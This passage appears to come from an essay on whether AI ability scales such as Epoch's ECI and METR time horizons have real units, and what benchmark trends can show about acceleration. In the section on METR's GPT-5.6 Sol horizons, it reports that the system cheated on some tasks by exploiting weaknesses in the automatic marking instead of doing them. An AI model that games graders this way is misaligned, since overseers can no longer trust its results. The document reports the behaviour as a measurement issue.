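One response to these problems is to define "reasoning" or "understanding" more fully. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, recommends applying Cronbach and Meehl's networks of related constructs to AI. Researchers would begin with a theory of how reasoning relates to other abilities and to behaviour. They would then build and check a benchmark for each simple task in the theory, such as continuing a series of numbers, and combine the results into a score for reasoning. Next, they would test whether that score correlates with scores for related abilities, such as working memory, and not with scores for unrelated ones, such as emotional intelligence.

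Freiesleben prefers this network approach to Borsboom's view that a test is valid only if a real attribute causes the scores. Researchers have traced the internal mechanisms behind some narrow abilities, such as addition, but not behind anything as broad as reasoning. With a network, they can test claims about reasoning without first settling whether reasoning exists inside the model. They also have an advantage over psychologists, because a language model can take hundreds of tests without getting tired.

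The proposal has not yet been tested in an experiment, and the results of one may be difficult to interpret. Larger models trained on more data tend to do better at almost everything. As Sühr and colleagues point out, benchmarks may correlate because they all reflect the amount of computation used in training. Reasoning scores would then correlate with working memory, as the theory predicts, but probably also with emotional intelligence, which is unrelated according to the theory. Comparing models trained with similar amounts of computation would make the test more informative. Freiesleben also borrows the starting theory from human psychology and advises researchers to suspect the benchmarks first when the results disagree with it. This advice is understandable while benchmarks are as flawed as Bean and colleagues found, but it could protect the assumption that AI abilities are organized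 like human ones, which the test is supposed to examine.

The instrumental defence of benchmarks needs no theory of reasoning, because on this view a score need only predict something useful, such as which of two systems will do a job better. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a model that scores 95 per cent on a random sample of examination questions should score about 95 per cent on other questions of the same kind, whether or not it understands them. The best evidence for the defence concerns rankings. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues made new versions of the test sets for two well-known image-recognition benchmarks. The systems' accuracy changed considerably, but their order stayed the same. Sühr and colleagues summarize Moritz Hardt's argument that such stability explains why benchmarks have driven so much progress. An ordinal attribute would be enough for this purpose.

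Rankings are less dependable when the systems differ in their training data, as commercial language models do. Other researchers have found cases in which accuracy on an old test set was unrelated to accuracy on a new one, or even fell as the other rose. Sühr and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality did not transfer to language models. The models' ranks on the questionnaires did not match their ranks on related practical tasks.

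Even a sound score may not predict anything useful without more information. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) found in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that 79 per cent of 210 safety benchmarks relied mainly or only on proportions of passes and failures. On one such benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8 per cent of harmful requests about self-harm and 95.1 per cent of hateful ones, but hateful requests were nearly three times as common in a sample of real conversations. Multiplying each failure rate by how often such requests occur gives about 1 unrefused self-harm request and about 7 unrefused hateful ones per 100,000, though these figures don't measure how much harm would follow.

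A benchmark score can be enough for some decisions even if it doesn't show that a system understands its task. A firm that wants a system to fill in tax forms can have an accountant check a few hundred completed forms without deciding whether the system understands tax law. But tax law changes, and the firm can't check forms for rules that don't exist yet. If the firm expects the system to handle new rules because it "understands" tax law, the firm is assuming that success on the old forms predicts success on new ones, which the original score didn't test.

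## Whether AI ability scales have real units

No single benchmark can track AI progress for long. Early systems all score close to zero on a hard benchmark, and a few years later the best systems all score close to 100 per cent, so it can't distinguish among them at either stage. Researchers therefore combine many benchmarks into one scale of ability. People then use the scale to say how fast AI is improving, which requires units of ability, not just a ranking.

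### How benchmarks become one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, collected 1,324 scores of 179 AI systems on 38 benchmarks. The average system had taken only about seven of the benchmarks. To fill the gaps, they assumed that each system has a single capability, *c*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, *d*, and a slope, *s*:

expected score = *e*ˢ⁽ᶜ⁻ᵈ⁾ ÷ (1 + *e*ˢ⁽ᶜ⁻ᵈ⁾)

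This is the item response model with a slope, except that AI systems replace the pupils and whole benchmarks replace the questions. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the expected scores closest to the real ones.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, uses the same formula for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4 points, but different slopes:

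| Capability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Suppose one system scores 59 per cent on WeirdML and another scores 25 per cent on ARC-AGI. The formula gives the first a capability of 150 and the second 140, although they have no benchmark in common. In practice, Epoch requires at least four informative scores per system and reports a 90 per cent interval for each system's capability.

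As in the Rasch model, the zero point is arbitrary. So is the size of the unit, because steeper slopes can make up for smaller gaps. Epoch fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two scores have no margin of error only because they are set by definition. Any uncertainty about the distance between the two systems is included in the intervals of all the others.

According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the scale is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. This amounts to claiming an interval scale.

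### Whether progress sped up

In Epoch's tables, the best system in March 2023 was GPT-4, with an ECI of 125.8. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The best score rose by 16.9 points in the 21 months from GPT-4 to o1 and by 17 points in the 13 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that progress sped up by about 60 per cent.

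Now suppose we subtract 120 from every score and take the natural logarithm. All the systems stay in the same order, but the earlier period becomes the faster one. If we subtract 100 instead, the two periods come out nearly equal. The table is simple arithmetic on Epoch's scores, and Epoch doesn't report the last two rows:

| Scale | Gain per month, March 2023 to December 2024 | Gain per month, August 2025 to September 2026 |
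|---|---|---|
| ECI | 0.80 | 1.31 |
| Logarithm of (ECI − 100) | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Logarithm of (ECI − 120) | 0.065 | 0.035 |

Nobody has proposed using these logarithms, and the numbers 100 and 120 are arbitrary. But if the index only ranks systems, all three rows are equally legitimate, so the question of whether progress sped up has no answer.

A defender of the index can reply that the formula rules out the logarithms. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, a system five points above the difficulty should score 74 per cent, wherever on the scale the benchmark lies. On the last row's scale, a five-point gap becomes 0.41 between 130 and 135 but 0.15 between 150 and 155, so equal gaps no longer correspond to equal scores. If real benchmark scores follow the logistic curve in the formula, we can choose only the zero point and the unit, and progress on these benchmarks did speed up.

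The evidence for the logistic curve is weak, though. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 per cent. It explained 86.8 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4 for the logistic curve, and the two did about equally well at predicting scores left out of the fit. Yet they imply different units. With the straight line, raising a score from 80 to 90 per cent takes as much extra capability as raising it from 50 to 60, while with the logistic curve it takes twice as much.

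Another difficulty is that the formula allows each benchmark its own slope, so even the logarithmic scale nearly fits it. On ARC-AGI, a logistic curve drawn on the last row's scale to agree with Epoch's curve at 20 and 80 per cent gives 55 per cent where Epoch's gives 50. The typical error in Ho and colleagues' fit is about 10 percentage points, so a difference of 5 is hard to detect. On WeirdML, whose slope is much shallower, the new curve gives 63 per cent instead of 50. The best evidence about units should therefore come from benchmarks like WeirdML, on which both weak and strong systems get some of the credit, provided enough systems have been tested on them.

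Even if the units are real, noise makes changes in the trend hard to identify. Ho and colleagues found that the rate of improvement nearly doubled in April 2024. But when they applied the same method to simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38 per cent of the time on average. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations and other evidence to confirm them.

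The issue became more pressing in November 2026, when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported on its review of Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on the index Anthropic uses, its systems had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calls this progress on the ECI. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The interval presumably reflects noise in the scores. Spacing the scale differently would change the 1.9 and perhaps shift the whole interval.

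### Hours as a measure of ability

METR's own scale is in hours. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to an AI system. It then fits a logistic curve of the system's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The system's time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50 per cent. A horizon of 12 hours means that the system should complete about half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours, not that the system works for 12 hours.

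Hours are real units of task length, so a 12-hour task is exactly twice as long as a 6-hour one. But being able to do tasks twice as long doesn't by itself mean an AI has twice the ability. Similarly, we could describe high jumpers by the height they clear half the time. A bar at 1.80 metres is twice as high as one at 90 centimetres, but a person who can just clear the higher bar doesn't have legs twice as strong as someone who can just clear the lower one.

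The success rate we choose also matters. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these horizons from METR's data file:

| System | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |

Opus can handle tasks twice as long if half of the attempts may fail, but only 6 per cent longer if at most a fifth may fail. Both ratios correctly describe task length, but neither measures how many times more able Opus is. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50 per cent success rate is a low bar and that reliability is the main weakness of these systems.

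An optimist could point to the agreement between METR's scale and Epoch's. When Epoch launched its index, a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. Ho and colleagues found that capability explained 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Two scales can rank systems in the same order without having a straight-line relationship, because stretching either scale unevenly would bend the line. The result is a little like Regnault's finding that air thermometers agreed with one another. However, it comes from a modest number of systems, and both scales use logistic curves and tasks that a computer can mark. It also doesn't settle which scale to prefer for judging progress, since a steady gain on Epoch's index is an ever larger gain in hours.

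The estimated hours are often very uncertain. Metavert gives a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours for Opus 4.6. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the system solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little evidence of where its ability ends. The estimates also depend on which tasks are used. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated 14 systems with a larger set of tasks, and most of the new values fell within the old intervals. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gave an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes on the older set. Metavert gives 49 minutes, although the 50 per cent horizon hardly differs.

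In June 2026 METR published three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. They differ in how METR scored the attempts in which the system cheated, for example by exploiting a weakness in the marking instead of doing the task. The first figure is given to the nearest six minutes, yet the last is at least 24 times as large. METR didn't consider any of them robust.

Repeating the tests would make each figure more precise but wouldn't show which one is accurate, because the figures estimate different things, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 do. A cheated task should count as a failure if the aim is to find out what work the system can do, but as a success if the aim is to find out how often it can get past an automatic marker.

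Metavert found no update to METR's page between 8 May and 6 October 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a newer figure, but for *Think Fast*, a set of tasks that systems must answer without writing out any reasoning. Astra's estimated 50 per cent horizon on these tasks is between 8 minutes and an hour. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly all of them.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, complains that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. If they all took twice as long as a typical programmer, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be. The doubling time would stay the same, so METR's trend could still be right. But the doubling time would change if the people were especially slow at long tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites data from OpenAI on its own staff's use of AI, in which the length of real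 tasks completed at 80 per cent success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

### One ability or several

Both scales give each system a single number, though Ho and colleagues admit that no single number can fully describe a system's abilities. The errors in their predictions show a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while several Claude systems did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Greg Burnham of Epoch found that two numbers explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. One is close to the ECI, and he called the other "Claudiness" because it is high for systems that are good at coding and poor at vision and mathematics.

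The problem gets worse if we put people on the scale as well. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI systems. So no single order of difficulty is right for both, which violates the independence condition of conjoint measurement. The paper proposes describing each test taker by four abilities instead of one.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures using more than 4,000 systems' answers to questions from six benchmarks. Four of them show the main result. Lower misfit is better. The prediction score is the chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one among answers left out of the fit, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

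| Abilities assumed | Misfit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| One for each benchmark, all unrelated | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| A single general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A general ability plus an unrelated one for each benchmark | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| The same, but the benchmark abilities may be related | 0.04 | 0.77 |

The last structure fits the data best but predicts badly, because it is flexible enough to fit chance patterns. The third both fits and predicts well. A single general ability also does surprisingly well, so one number is a reasonable but incomplete summary.

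Hardy and colleagues also found that some questions remained related in ways that none of the six structures could explain. This happens, for example, when two questions are nearly duplicates. A system that gets one right will get the other right, and counting both makes the total look more precise than it is.

They estimated how much performance improves with a system's size, and checked how consistent this relationship was across different kinds of systems. On an index where 1 means perfectly consistent, ordinary benchmark scores reached 0.53 and estimated general ability reached 0.97. This is encouraging for people who want units, because physicists also found that their laws became more regular as their thermometers improved. But all six structures multiply and add amounts of ability, so comparing them can't show whether ability is a quantity.

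In a master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that the dominant factor in such analyses, which looks like a general ability, is often a stand-in for the size of the system. If we tested children aged 5 to 15 on reading, drawing and running, the older ones would do better at everything, and a statistician who didn't know their ages might conclude that all three depend on one talent. In Kearns's statistical model, size influences several separate abilities, which influence the scores. The dominant factor then disappears, and the model predicts results on new benchmarks better than an alternative that ignores measurement error. General ability could still be real, though, because larger systems may have more of it.

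### Scales anchored in people or in computation

Epoch's index depends on which systems and benchmarks are in the data. Splitting one benchmark into two would double its weight and change the results without adding any information. Some researchers therefore want to tie the scale to something outside AI.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, use the world's population. They took questions with known human success rates from five sources, including the international school assessments PISA and TIMSS. The people who took those tests aren't typical of humanity, so the researchers described them to a language model and asked it to estimate what share of all people would succeed, *p*. The difficulty level of a question is then:

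level = −log(*p*)

If the logarithm has base 10, one person in ten succeeds at level 1, one in a hundred at level 2 and one in a thousand at level 3. The researchers estimate the base separately for each type of ability or knowledge, so that the levels are comparable. They checked the language model by having it estimate the results of a whole sample from those of a subgroup. They report that the errors were low and the order of the questions was mostly correct. On the resulting scales, current AI systems score higher relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities.

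Romero and colleagues treat the levels as a ratio scale. The levels have a meaningful zero, at which everyone succeeds, and equal steps divide the share of successful people by the same factor. But this makes them a scale of rarity, and equal steps in rarity needn't be equal steps in the attribute. Suppose men's heights follow a bell curve with an average of 175 cm and a standard deviation of 7 cm. About one man in ten is at least 184 cm tall, one in a hundred is at least 191, one in a thousand 197 and one in ten thousand 201. The levels are equally spaced, but the steps in height shrink from 7 cm to 4. We can check this for height with a tape measure. The scale also ends just below level 10, where only one of the world's eight billion people would succeed, so it can't grade questions that nobody can answer.

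Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, uses computation instead, partly to get past that limit. The test taker sees the beginning of a sequence, such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro", and has to continue it. Here the rule is to go clockwise around the Mediterranean. The difficulty depends on how hard it would be to find the rule by searching:

difficulty in bits = −log₂(probability of the rule) + log₂(number of steps needed to apply it)

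A small language model assigns the probability to the wording of the rule, given the visible terms. If the probability is 1 in 1,024 and applying the rule takes 64 steps, the difficulty is 10 + 6, or 16 bits. A systematic search would then take up to about 2^16, or 65,536, steps, and each further bit doubles the work. Because the examiner starts from the rule, the method can produce a question and estimate its difficulty before any system has solved it.

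Hernández-Orallo gave the test to twelve language models. The rank correlation was −0.79 between difficulty and success, and 0.76 between the systems' abilities and the ECI. Rank correlations depend only on order, so stretching the scale of bits unevenly would not change them. These results are therefore good evidence that the test puts questions and systems in a sensible order, but they are not evidence about its units.

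The proposal still comes closer than the others to what Michell asks for, because it includes a theory of what a unit is. It could also yield a risky prediction. If a system solved these problems by searching, doubling its computing time should let it solve questions one bit harder, whether its previous limit was 20 bits or 100. A failed prediction might only show that the system has better methods than searching. The number of bits also depends on which language model supplies the probabilities, and the estimates are upper limits because nobody can be sure of having found the shortest wording of a rule.

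METR has also tried measuring in dollars. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment in which six AI systems tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which people spend about $2,500 for each 1 per cent improvement. METR estimated the budget below which each system was the better value, at between $0 and $3,300. According to Zvi's *AI #197*, in December 2026 OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how poorly a system predicts the next piece of text. Like hours, dollars and perplexity have clear units, but someone would still have to show how they relate to ability.

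### Which comparisons need units

A firm choosing between two equally expensive systems only needs to know which is better at its work. A government could require extra safety tests for every system that ranks above GPT-5, and stretching the scale would not change which systems had to take them. In November 2026, Zvi reported in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra had matched Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI. Stretching the scale would not break that tie either, though choosing different benchmarks might.

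Forecasts do need units. Epoch's best score rose by 17 points in the 13 months to September 2026. If it rises by another 17 in the next 13, it will reach 184 in October 2027. But if progress is steady on the logarithmic scale with 120 subtracted, the score will reach about 194. Epoch's rough rule is that five points double the time horizon, so the extra ten points would make it four times as long. Ho and colleagues extended their own trend and forecast a horizon of 17 weeks in October 2028, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. That interval doesn't allow for progress being steady on some other scale.

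Some claims about relative speed don't need units of ability, because they compare the time taken to get from one level to another. If one company takes a year to get from the level of GPT-4 to that of GPT-5 and another takes six months, the second is twice as fast on average, on any scale that ranks the systems in the same order. The same applies to METR's claim that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. If Anthropic would have needed two years without AI assistance to reach a level that it reached in one, then the assistance doubled its speed, whatever the size of an ECI point. METR estimated that about 80 per cent of the acceleration came from the use of AI, but called the figure very uncertain. The time Anthropic would have needed without AI also has to be estimated, because it can't be observed.
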